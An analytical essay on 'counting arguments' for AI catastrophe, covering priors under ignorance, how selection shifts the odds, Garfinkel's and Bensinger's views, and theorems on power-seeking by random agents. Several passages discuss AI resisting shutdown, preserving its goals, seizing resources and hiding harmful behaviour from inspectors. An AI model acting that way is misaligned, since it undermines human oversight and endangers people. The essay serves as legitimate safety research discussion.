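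Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, goes further and argues that a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. If we are completely ignorant about the two coins on display, he thinks, we should believe "exactly one head" only as strongly as "a head on the first coin and a tail on the second", even though the second is just one way for the first to be true. Probabilities cannot work like this, because the probability of "exactly one head" has to be the sum of the probabilities of the two ways it can happen.

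On either view, someone who knew nothing about what an AI would do could not conclude that its effects will probably be bad, or that they will probably be fine. But a person who starts with every possible probability function will never learn anything. After 98 As, some members of the committee still hold Smithson's hypothesis and expect a B. To learn from experience, we need to dismiss some members and have grounds for choosing which.

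### Does the choice of measure matter?

Defenders of the counting argument have a good reply to most of this. They can concede that no measure is uniquely correct but say this hardly matters, because outcomes that are good for people will be a tiny part of the outcome space under any measure that wasn't chosen to get a particular answer. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made this argument about goals, saying that under every measure that seems reasonable, an AI would care about things that differ from human values.

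The cube factory helps to show why this is plausible. The probability that a side is between 0.5 and 0.500001 feet long is one in a million if we spread probability evenly over lengths, about the same if we spread it over areas, and about three quarters of that if we spread it over volumes. All three measures make such a cube extremely unlikely. A narrow target gets a low probability from any weighting that doesn't rise steeply at the target. Pointing to the paradoxes and concluding that good outcomes might as well be common therefore doesn't answer the defender.

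But a factory would be likely to make cubes of this size if it had an order for them and a very accurate machine. A weighting of all possible cubes by how likely the factory was to make them would have an enormous spike at half a foot and almost nothing anywhere else. Someone who knew nothing about the factory would not choose that weighting, yet plenty of factories make things to order. Similarly, almost none of the roughly 10¹⁴³ possible strings of a hundred letters and spaces make sense, but people write sensible sentences all day. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible ones to have arisen at random, an argument that ignores natural selection.

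The defender is counting weightings, and argues that because most of the ones that seem reasonable to us make good outcomes rare, good outcomes are probably unlikely. This argument has the same gap as the original. We have no natural measure for the set of weightings either, and nobody chooses one at random to determine what happens. A particular process will determine what the AI does, so we need to know what that process tends to produce. The weightings that seem reasonable to someone who knows nothing about the process may all be badly wrong about it.

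Another commenter on the same essay illustrated the point with a biased coin that comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but a person who has seen the tosses can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 60%, so it would be silly to infer that anyone who guesses will be badly wrong. The inference does work for lottery tickets, because each ticket is equally likely to win. The first commenter replied that one can always count the cases and multiply by their relative probabilities. This is true, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those probabilities.

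The reply does show that if good effects are very rare, something would have to favour them very heavily to make a good result likely, and this is unlikely to happen by luck. People who expect an AI to have large and good effects should be able to say what that something is. The owner of the bicycle lock can point to the combination, but it is much less obvious what would favour good effects from an AI.

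### Ignorance and high stakes

If nobody can tell what a very capable AI would do, and the possibilities include human extinction, that ignorance may be reason enough to presume the AI is dangerous until somebody shows otherwise.

We often reason this way, and rightly. Someone who finds an unfamiliar mushroom in the woods should not eat it. It doesn't follow that the mushroom is probably deadly, and in fact only a small minority of species are. The meal is worth so little compared with a life that even a small chance of poisoning is enough to settle the matter. More generally, if a precaution costs *C* and would reliably prevent a loss of *L*, then it is worth taking on average whenever the probability of the loss, *p*, satisfies

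**p > C ÷ L**

If the loss would be a thousand times as bad as the cost of the precaution, a probability of just over 0.1% is enough to justify taking it. Step 3 of the counting argument requires a probability of more than 50%. So someone could think the argument fails completely and still support very expensive precautions.

Not knowing the odds may be a further reason for caution. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first suggests that red is more likely than blue and the second suggests the opposite. These people seem to prefer bets whose odds they know, and defenders of imprecise probabilities think this can be rational.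 Similarly, someone whose probabilities of an AI catastrophe range from 1% to 40% might act as if the probability were 40%. This would be a way to handle uncertainty, and it would give nobody a reason to believe that 40% is correct.

A defender of the counting argument could use this by dropping step 3. "Dangerous" need not mean "probably harmful", since we call a mountain dangerous if one climber in fifty dies on it. They could then argue that the stakes are enormous and we can't rule out a disaster, so AI is dangerous until we know more. This is a much better argument, but the count of outcomes now adds very little to it. The argument needs a probability of disaster that is too high to ignore, and we estimate that by looking at how people build AI systems and how the systems behave.

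The argument also needs more than ignorance. We can describe many disasters that we can't rule out, including a plague that only a very capable AI could have stopped. If complete ignorance justified presuming that building the AI would be disastrous, it would equally justify presuming that not building it would be. To prefer one precaution over the other, we need some reason to think that one disaster is more likely, worse, or harder to recover from.

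If there are such grounds, it may be reasonable to make developers show that a system is safe before using it. Aviation regulators require this of every new airliner, and they don't have to believe that most new designs would crash.

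## How the way a system is built changes the odds

If each of an airliner's hundred windows could be open or shut, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about a million trillion trillion. Almost all of them would have at least one window open, and only one would have every window shut. Yet passengers don't find windows open in flight, because airliners are built with windows that don't open.

In a May 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel criticized the classic arguments for AI risk, saying there is "a big gap" between a claim about what share of possible AI systems would behave badly and a claim about what people will build. There are many more ways to build a floor with holes than a solid one, but we still walk into unfamiliar buildings without looking down. For nearly everything people make with care, the fact that most possible designs have some property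 doesn't show that the one people build will probably have it.

Garfinkel also gives a case without a designer, in which a person visits someone's home. The visitor could rank the possible arrangements of the matter in a room in many ways. A sheet of paper torn into a hundred shreds can lie in far more ways than an intact sheet, so most of these rankings put some arrangement of shreds at the top. By the counting argument's reasoning, the visitor would probably want to tear up everything in sight. Garfinkel suggests that evolution worked against people like that because others would not have invited them into their homes.

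He also imagines training a toy train to stop just before a fork in its track, by giving it negative feedback whenever it stops too early or too late. Most of its possible journeys go past the fork. Adding a million more forks, with some branches ending in Antarctica or in space, would make nearly every possible journey go past the stopping point, but the training would be no harder. This is a very easy case, because the trainer can see where the train stops and cares about nothing else, but it shows that the number of bad possibilities can grow enormously without making a good result harder to get.

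This is reassuring about AI only if the process of building AI systems favours benign designs, as the process of building airliners favours shut windows. Garfinkel accepts this condition. He doesn't think it is impossible to get from the count to a conclusion of danger, and he says people have tried to do so in recent years. He objects that the classic writings relied on the count and gave too little reason to think the building process would go wrong.

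### Odds and bits

The probability of a good result is the number of good possibilities times their average chance of coming about. The same is true of bad results, so dividing one by the other gives:

**odds of good to bad = (number good ÷ number bad) × (average chance of each good one ÷ average chance of each bad one)**

The first ratio is the count, and the second describes the selection process. Step 3 of the counting argument leaves out the second ratio, which amounts to assuming it is close to 1.

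In the kitchen with ten objects, 100 arrangements suit the owner and 3,628,700 don't, so the first ratio is 1 to 36,287. Suppose the owner hires a tidier who is on average a million times as likely to produce each suitable arrangement as each unsuitable one. The odds of a suitable kitchen are then 1,000,000 ÷ 36,287, or about 28 to 1, a probability of about 96%. Even with a factor that large, the tidier gets the kitchen wrong about one time in 29, which most people would find too often.

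Such large ratios are easier to handle in bits. One bit of selection doubles the odds of a good result, two bits multiply them by four, and so on. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition:

**log₂(odds) = log₂(number good ÷ number bad) + bits of selection**

For the kitchen, the first term on the right is about −15.1, so it takes about 15 bits of selection to make a suitable arrangement as likely as not. The tidier's factor of a million provides 19.9 bits, and the extra 4.8 bits give the same 28 to 1 odds as before. In the larger kitchen, where a billion arrangements of twenty objects suit the owner, even odds require about 31 bits. Going from ten objects to twenty makes suitable arrangements about 67,000 times rarer but only roughly doubles the number of bits needed.

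Fifteen bits is not much information. The answers to fifteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions could supply it, and a page of written instructions can hold far more. But the information has to be relevant. A telephone directory contains millions of bits, and none of them help anyone decide where to keep the knives in a kitchen. We can work out from the count how many bits a good result needs, but not whether anybody supplies them.

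A defender of the counting argument can use the same formula. If a good future needed a thousand bits of selection and developers supplied 980, the odds would still be about a million to one against it. So the work developers put into their systems doesn't answer the argument unless it supplies nearly all the necessary bits. But people do sometimes supply all of them. Having every window shut on the airliner takes a hundred bits, and one instruction that applies to every window supplies them.

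### The comparison with evolution

The creationist argument that working proteins are too rare to have arisen at random leaves out the second ratio in the same way. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and few of the possible chains do anything useful. In *Devious Distortions*, Kirk Durston defends his claim that the sequences behind protein families are astonishingly improbable. According to Gyges, creationists like to quote figures such as one in 10⁷⁷ or one in 10¹⁵⁰.

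These figures describe the chance of getting a whole protein at once. Gyges likens reasoning from them to arguing that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Mutations are random, but natural selection keeps the helpful ones and discards many of the harmful ones, so later mutations add to earlier successes.

A bicycle lock with twenty dials has a hundred billion billion combinations, far too many for a thief to try. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 200 tries. The clicks make this possible for the thief, and evolution can work in steps because things that work in biology tend to resemble other things that work. Gyges gives the example of the proteins we use to see red and green, which are about 96% similar, so evolution could get one from the other without starting afresh. In *On two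 blog posts of Jerry Coyne*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that an essay against Darwinism by David Gelernter fails mostly because of bad mathematics and computer science, not any detail of biology.

Much of this carries over to AI. Developers regularly build useful AI systems, even though almost every setting of the numbers in a large neural network produces only noise. Someone who only counted settings would wrongly conclude that nobody could build such a system. Anyone who expects very capable AI, as in step 2 of the counting argument, already accepts that training can find useful settings among vastly more useless ones. Gyges adds that developers start from existing systems and data produced by people, so they are searching near something familiar.

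But natural selection favours proteins that work, which are what a biologist needs to explain, whereas AI training favours systems that score well, and the dispute is about whether those systems will be safe. Selecting for high scores may or may not also produce safety. Natural selection produced snake venom, for example, which helps snakes but harms the animals they bite.

Evolution also continues after failures, because even when huge numbers of organisms die, the rest carry on. We could not learn this way from an AI that killed everyone. But developers have some advantages over evolution, because they can look ahead, examine a system before using it and change their minds. Gyges accepts that things could go very wrong if researchers badly misjudged how big a step they were taking or how well they understood their existing systems, and doesn't claim that AI is inherently safe.

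Gyges also argues that the counting argument has always been at the core of MIRI's position. Among other evidence, Gyges cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which says a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. Gyges thinks such a phrase makes sense only if we imagine drawing a mind at random from a vast space. This seems too strong, because if training were a hopeless way to instil human values, the claim could be true whatever the size of the space. But then the case for it would have to come from facts about training.

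### Why developers might notice in time

Garfinkel's optimism depends a good deal on when developers would discover their mistakes. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question-and-answer session from 2020, he considers a house-cleaning robot whose only aim is to minimise dust. This is a bad aim for a very powerful machine, which might treat people as a source of dust. But the robot would have to learn to clean before it learned anything more ambitious. Garfinkel expects its developers to see the problem during training, probably before the robot could work a door knob and certainly before it could take over the world.

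Garfinkel uses the example to argue against what he calls the "process orthogonality thesis", which says that making a system capable and giving it goals are separate jobs, so developers could finish the first and then botch the second. This thesis is about how people build minds, whereas Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist. Garfinkel thinks that most changes to a system during training affect both its capabilities and its goals. He allows for exceptions. Adding a minus sign in the right place might turn Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, into a program that tries to lose, though it would probably be worse at losing than it had been at winning.

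A commenter suggested that with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, giving the system abilities and giving it the right goal looked more like separate jobs. Garfinkel replied that if GPT-3 had a goal, it was to produce text that would not be surprising to find on the internet, and the same training had given it both this goal and the ability to achieve it. Getting it to write better novels than people do would require changing both its goal and its abilities. Developers also can't write a formula for a novel's quality, so they would need a way to teach the system what readers want. Garfinkel takes this as a reason to expect methods of instilling the right goals to improve as AI becomes more useful.

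The commenter also pointed out that joint learning could make matters worse. Developers might know exactly which goals they wanted but be unable to give them to the system, because every method that produced the abilities also produced the wrong goals. Garfinkel agreed that this was possible but wasn't very worried, because no sane person would want to use a system they knew to be disastrous. Developing goals and abilities together therefore gives developers a chance to see bad goals while the system is still weak, but it doesn't make the goals good. How much that chance helps depends on whether developers look, what they can see and how they respond.

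Gradual progress gives developers more chances to notice problems. If AI improves over many years and training runs, they will see many systems of middling ability before any system could cause a catastrophe. Garfinkel argued that for an accidental disaster to happen, training methods that looked promising would have to keep producing murderous systems, and people would have to fail to notice until one of those systems was powerful enough to kill. He doubted both, and expected failed attempts at deception to come before successful ones. In 2020 he put the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1% and 1%. By 2023 he was giving figures in the low to mid single-digit percentages.

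Much of the case for concern still holds if progress is gradual. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) relied heavily on a sudden leap in ability, but Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which responds to Garfinkel among others, puts less emphasis on such a leap.

Garfinkel's third reason for hope is that feedback may produce real aversions, as evolution did. Setting fire to your own family was a bad way to pass on your genes, and people today don't want to do it, without first having to work out that it would be bad for their genes. People who worry about AI often draw nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but we now pursue many other goals, so they conclude that a selection process can produce minds that aim at something other than what it selected for.

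Violence sometimes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, yet most people strongly dislike hurting others, even in situations that our ancestors never met. Some drone operators, for example, develop post-traumatic stress disorder. Garfinkel expects that few of us would kill a chimpanzee with our bare hands for ten dollars, even if nobody would ever know. Developers could penalise violence in an AI much more consistently than evolution penalised it in humans, so they might produce a stronger aversion.

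Human behavior supports both sides to some extent. Garfinkel notes that people find it easier to kill with a drone than with their hands, which suggests that an aversion weakens in situations less like those that produced it. Some people have no aversion to killing. A very capable AI would face situations quite unlike its training, and a small weakening of its aversions might matter a great deal if it had enough power.

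### What selection misses

Developers can select only on what they can observe. If the kitchen's owner inspects the tidier's work from the doorway, the 100 suitable arrangements all look right, but so do 10,000 others, including some with the knives in a low drawer that a child can open. If the tidier keeps going until the kitchen passes inspection, and every arrangement that passes is equally likely, the probability of a suitable one is 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 1%. The inspection supplies about 8.5 bits of selection, and the owner needs nearly 7 more to reach even odds. To get them, the owner needs to open the drawers or hire a tidier who cares about the child, because more inspections from the same doorway would not supply them.

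With AI the difficulty may be greater, since a capable system might behave differently when it expects inspection. Another commenter asked Garfinkel to imagine that Facebook's algorithm for choosing posts had learned to keep users on the site by making them depressed, but avoided doing so whenever engineers might notice. Garfinkel thought such an algorithm could cause addiction or political polarisation but would not threaten human existence. He assumed that its reward would come from single browsing sessions, so it would have no long-term aims. It would also have to try some very strange things to learn to manipulate the wider world, and he expected people to notice them.

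The commenter answered that Facebook would want the algorithm to look further ahead than one session, because a user who quits in disgust may stay away for months. The commenter also didn't think we could be confident either way about whether a system would attract attention by doing something alarming before it was clever enough to hide it. That seems right, because small failures are useful warnings only if systems tend to commit them before they can hide them, and gradual progress does not guarantee this order.

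A system can also be good enough to sell and still be unsafe. Companies have a reason to fix faults that bother their customers, but some faults mostly harm other people. Another participant in the 2020 discussion gave the examples of automated advertising and stock trading, where a company may make more money by ignoring the interests of users or other investors. The market might then favour less safe systems. This worry is strongest for harms that a company can survive, and much weaker for a disaster that would kill its own staff and customers.

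Some developers may not want a benign system, in which case their skill would make things worse. Garfinkel considered states that might build a destructive AI as a deterrent, like a nuclear weapon, and groups that might want to destroy humanity. He thought both were unlikely to lead to extinction, partly because few people want to destroy the world and because building such a system would at first take a lot of computing power and skill.

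Some failures allow no second attempt. Flying is so safe partly because aircraft designers learn from crashes, and developers can likewise learn from an AI that tries to seize power and fails. Garfinkel thinks such attempts might well fail, partly because people could ask earlier AI systems for help. But no test can fully reproduce the position of an AI that could overpower everyone. Developers would have to predict its behavior from how it had behaved in weaker positions, and they might have to get the prediction right the first time.

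Competition may lead companies to stop checking their systems too soon. Garfinkel gives the example of Microsoft, which released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. The chatbot threatened Google's main source of income, so Google hurried to develop its own, Bard. He thought both companies had moved faster than they would have without the pressure, at a time when chatbots often stated falsehoods as fact.

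He doubts that this would extend to extreme risks that companies recognise. He can't picture a firm releasing a system that it believed had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and thinks rival firms in that position would ask their government for a binding rule. He finds it much easier to imagine people ignoring a speculative risk of 0.25%. But if a hundred releases each carried an independent 0.25% risk of catastrophe, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or about 22%. Rival states have a harder problem than rival firms, because no higher authority can enforce an agreement between states.

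Competition might even favour the dangerous trait, a willingness to gather power. As one of Garfinkel's questioners observed, an AI with this trait has more ways to achieve its goals than one without it, so groups that build such AIs may beat groups that don't. This pressure towards ambitious systems is real but limited, because a developer gains nothing from an AI that takes power from the developer too.

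### What a prior about building has to contain

A useful prior for the behaviour of an AI system has to describe the people and methods that produce it. At a minimum it needs three probabilities. Let *f* be the probability that ordinary training gives a system a serious fault, *d* the probability that somebody detects the fault before the system goes into use, and *r* the probability that the developers release the system anyway after detecting it. Then:

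**P(faulty system in use) = *f* × [(1 − *d*) + *d* × *r*]**

In an invented example where *f* is 20%, *d* is 90% and *r* is 5%, the answer is about 3%. If the fault is hard for inspectors to detect, so that *d* falls to 20%, the answer rises to about 16%. If inspectors still catch 90% of faults but competition raises *r* to 50%, the answer is 11%. Garfinkel and his critics disagree mainly about *f* and *d*, and the argument about competition is mostly about *r*.

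A count of outcomes is relevant only to *f*, and even to estimate *f* we would also need to know how strongly training selects and what it selects for. That depends partly on the inductive bias of gradient descent. Tests on real systems can give us some evidence about *f* and *d*, while *r* depends on money, law and the character of the people in charge.

To give the odds of a disaster and not just of a faulty system, the prior must also include assumptions about how much damage the fault could do, whether people could reverse it, and whether different systems would share their faults. If a hundred releases all used the same method, so that either all or none of them had a catastrophic fault, the 22% in the earlier example would fall back to 0.25%. But if one system had the fault, all hundred would have it, and nobody could rely on one of them to help stop another.

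## Counting plans and goals instead of outcomes

Two other versions of the counting argument start from something a capable AI might plausibly have, either a plan that works or a goal it pursues competently. Unlike the plain count of outcomes, they also offer a reason why the plan or goal would lead to harm.

### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger made the argument about plans in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, mainly to mean AI that can reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people can. He asks us to imagine picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write, with weights that depend on their length. We know only that the plan would achieve some extremely ambitious technical aim, such as inventing a fast computer simulation of a whole human brain. He thinks that pressing a button to carry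 out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

There are infinitely many plans, so they can't all be equally likely and must be weighted. Most of them would achieve nothing, just as an agent pressing random buttons in Minecraft leaves the city standing. Requiring the plan to work removes these harmless failures and leaves only plans powerful enough to do something very hard.

Bensinger gives three reasons why such plans would be deadly. Carrying out a plan for such a hard task requires a lot of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to succeed if it involves taking control of as many resources as possible and removing anything that might get in the way. This would endanger people, both because we are made of useful matter and depend on more of it, and because we might build a rival AI with a different plan.

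The second reason does most of the work, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose only one plan in a thousand seizes everything within reach. Suppose also that one in a million of these plans succeeds, compared with one in ten billion of the others. Then the successful plans divide like this:

**odds of seizing to not seizing, given success = (1 ÷ 999) × 10,000 ≈ 10 to 1**

So a feature that is rare among all plans can be common among those that succeed. This result depends heavily on the invented numbers, though. If seizing everything made success only ten times as likely, the odds that a successful plan involved it would be about 1 to 100.

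One commenter on the post didn't see why deadly plans would dominate once we favour short ones. Extra steps make a plan longer. If plans are strings of ones and zeros and each extra digit halves a plan's weight, then adding twenty digits for seizing resources makes a plan about a million times less likely at the outset. The longer plan might still end up more likely if those digits helped enough. Bensinger doesn't attempt the calculation, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

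Bensinger's next premise is that machine learning is on track to produce things that are "more like" random plans than like the plans a civilisation of human geniuses would make. This is a weaker claim than saying that developers pick plans at random. He argues that people have similar values and ways of thinking because of a lot of complicated machinery in the human brain, and that developers are building powerful general search processes without that machinery. He thinks training a system on human writing would not supply it, because a system can predict people without being like a person, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being like a cloud.

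Much of the discussion under the post was about this premise. One critic objected that gradient descent does not pick at random from all the networks that fit the data, and that human plans don't look random either, though evolution and learning are also search processes. A defender answered that training might still be a random draw with a different bias, and that the critic had to show that this bias favours safety. The critic replied that any process can be described as a random draw with some bias. That description is therefore uninformative until somebody specifies the bias and how it differs from that of human learning.

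That seems right, and the defender then suggested a better wording. In this version, biology and culture have shaped the distribution of human plans, and large neural networks lack much of that history, so their plans will differ from ours far more than one person's plans differ from another's. The defender no longer claims that the plans are random, only that they are strange. Other commenters doubted even that they would be strange, since language models learn from text that people wrote. The disagreement is hardest to settle for tasks like the brain simulation, where a system would have to go well beyond anything in that text.

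Developers can also reject plans that would work. Suppose reviewers read every workable plan and approve only 1% of those that involve seizing everything, but 90% of the rest. The odds that an approved plan involves seizing everything then fall from 10:1 in the example to about 1:9. Bensinger expects reviewers to do much worse than this, because nobody knows how to inspect an advanced AI's thinking and check what it is aiming at. If so, the case for danger depends much more on how bad people are at checking plans than on the proportion of deadly plans on the original list.

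### Goals that lead to the same means

Bensinger thought the danger was in the hard task itself, and that it was a mistake to locate it in agents. A commenter who shared his general worry strongly disagreed and said the whole problem was agents trying to achieve goals. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for an explicit argument with premises, Bensinger wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which gives goals a larger role.

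Instrumental convergence links goals to harm. Bostrom's list of means that would help with almost any goal includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to calculate the digits of π have unrelated final goals, but both could use more electricity, and neither would make much progress if someone switched it off.

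Bensinger points out that this is not enough for his conclusion. He needs "catastrophic" instrumental convergence, meaning that a wide variety of goals would lead an AI to kill everyone if it had the opportunity. He argues that most goals that place no value on human welfare would lead an AI to do this if it had an easy and reliable enough way. On this view, a very capable AI will be dangerous if developers don't try to give it the right goals. "Danger by default" here means danger when nobody makes any effort at safety.

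He also makes a much stronger claim, that even the most careful developers would probably fail to remove these incentives from an AI powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous ones. He supports this mainly by pointing to the difficulties researchers have had. For instance, MIRI's researchers could not work out how to specify an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't try to bring it about. Counting goals does not support this claim, because careful developers do not choose goals at random.

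### A theorem about most reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues formalized part of this reasoning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states. Where it goes next depends on its current state, its action and sometimes chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal agent takes the actions that collect the most reward.

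Consider a very small case. An agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or continue, which lets it choose between three others. It stays in its final state for ever, so the reward there is all that matters. We draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, which means that ties have zero probability. Each of the four states is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutting down is best only if the shutdown state has the highest, so

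**P(continuing is best) = 3 ÷ 4**

If an agent that continues can reach *n* final states, the probability is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), which is 99.9% when *n* is 999.

The distribution can be flat, bell-shaped or anything else, because only the order of the rewards matters. This is an advantage over the cube factory, where changing from lengths to volumes changed the answer. Here, if no reward is negative, we could square them all and the highest would still be the highest.

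The theorem itself doesn't assume that rewards are drawn independently. If a reward function makes shutting down the only best choice, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of the other three gives the highest reward to a state that the agent can reach only by continuing. So every reward function that favours shutting down has a partner that favours continuing, and different functions have different partners. Turner and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever one set of options contains a copy of another. In that sense, most ways of assigning a given list of rewards to the states favour the larger set. If the four rewards in the small case all differ, 18 of the 24 ways to assign them favour continuing.

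The result applies to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. If going left means dying at once, that move leads only to the "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, although hardly any of those functions resemble the game's real scoring.

"Power" in the paper's title means the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure it by how much reward an optimal agent could expect to collect from a position, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one final state expects 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two expects 2/3, because it takes the better one. More power in this sense is usually worth having, but getting it may require a detour. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads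 to the more powerful position is best for only a third of reward functions, because a more direct route earns more reward under the others.

The paper acknowledges that "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, though some may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. It only conjectures that AI agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theorems to cases where only some reward functions are plausible. It also speculates that optimal agents would tend to seek nearly all available resources, and so come into conflict with people.

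### Changing how the rewards are assigned

The figure of 3/4 depends on treating the four final states alike. Small changes to this assumption can greatly raise or lower the figure.

| How the final states get their rewards | Probability that continuing is best |
|---|---|
| All four rewards are independent draws from one distribution | 75% |
| The three states after continuing always share one reward | 50% |
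| The shutdown reward is a draw from 0 to 2, the others from 0 to 1 | 37.5% |
| Shutdown counts as nine separate states instead of one | 25% |
| Only finishing a task earns a reward, and the agent can finish it only by continuing | 100% |

The second row might describe an agent that can finish the same job in three slightly different ways and doesn't care which. It then compares only two things, finishing the job and shutting down, so the extra options add nothing. In the third row, somebody has made shutting down more attractive. Half the time the shutdown reward is above 1 and certain to be the highest, and the other half it has the usual one chance in four of being the highest. The probability of shutting down is therefore 5/8.

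The last row is a problem for anyone who wants to dismiss the theorem, because an agent can have a reason to stay switched on even if its goal wasn't drawn at random. An agent that cares only about fetching coffee has this reason until it has fetched the coffee. The random model can therefore understate the incentive for ordinary tasks. But here the incentive comes from what we know about the task, and it would be just as strong if there were only one way to continue.

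### Do random goals favour power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines what follows if a superintelligent agent's goals are random. The imagined agent, Sia, has desires that assign a number to every way the world might be. We know so little about her desires that the number we expect is the same for every world, and we can't infer how much she likes some worlds from how much she likes others. The descriptions of the worlds include what Sia does, so she may care about how she gets a result as well as the result itself.

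Gallow proves that if Sia faces only one choice, between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings her money or saves her life. With three or more acts, and desires that follow a bell curve, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over good and bad outcomes, so it is usually middling, whereas a more certain result is more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst.

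Gallow finds two other biases. In a simple choice about whether to change her desires, Sia will more often keep them, because a future self with the same desires will choose what she wants now. She also tends to favour acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. If there are four prizes, then, as in the shutdown calculation, the first is the best with probability 1/4, so she waits with probability 3/4.

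However, a bias towards having more choices later can favour risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she gets the same choice again. All else equal, she is much more likely to start by playing roulette than to take the safe option, because more choices may follow. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources. Even where a bias exists, the outcome it favours may still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the view that catastrophe is the default result of building superintelligence.

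The result still leaves room for a large risk. Gallow also proves that when Sia has *n* acts to choose from, each has a probability of at least 1 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. If one of three acts would kill everyone, the probability that Sia chooses it is at least 25%. This guaranteed minimum falls quickly as the number of acts rises, but if a machine's desires really were random, the risk would be too high to justify building it.

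The assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are unrelated is also very strange. Someone who wants a million paperclips will normally want them whether the factory runs on coal or solar power. One critic objected that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. In reply to such objections, Gallow asked which probabilities he should use instead to make sense of claims about random desires. This is a fair challenge. People who say that "most goals" lead to power-seeking need to explain what they mean by "most", and a realistic explanation would have to take into account how agents get their goals.

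Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different kind of random agent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he assumes that the agent cares only about final outcomes, and that every way of assigning its preferences to those outcomes is equally likely. He excludes agents that don't care what happens. On his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

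Suppose one path lets the agent do everything it could do on another path, and something more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the first path than the second. If the agent could do better on the first path whatever its goals, it will choose that path with probability 1. He proves weaker results for cases where the options match only after we relabel the outcomes.

These results give some support to Bostrom's list. A dead agent can get only the outcome that would happen without it, and a living one could usually get the same outcome by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Gallow and Tarsney differ largely because Gallow's agent, Sia, may have preferences about how she reaches an outcome, and these can outweigh her preferences about the outcome itself. Tarsney's agent has no such preferences,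 and he leaves open how much adding them would change his results.

But real choices rarely expand every option at once, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power will predict what a random agent does. For example, an agent might have to choose between two paths, each with the same four possible outcomes. On the first path, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. On the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

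An agent that is happy with every outcome except one disaster prefers the first path, where it can avoid the disaster for certain, to the second, where its chance of avoiding it is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second path, where its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which path a random agent will probably take without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

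Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about agents that have a real chance of nearly absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. It predicts much less about agents in a world like ours, where many others can resist and pursuing power is risky. He adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's choice of toppings, all of them have complete power over the pizza. He also says he has not argued that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals.

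Philosophers dispute even goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that a rational agent need not try to preserve its goals.

### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

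Thorstad illustrates the gaps with money. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He does pursue money in that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Very few people go on to seek control of the whole world, partly, he thinks, because most of us find the idea unappealing.

A simple formula shows what each step requires. Suppose an agent would gain *G* from total control and minds the harm to people by an amount *H*. An attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and failure costs the agent *L*. The attempt is worth making only if

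**p × (G − H) > (1 − p) × L**

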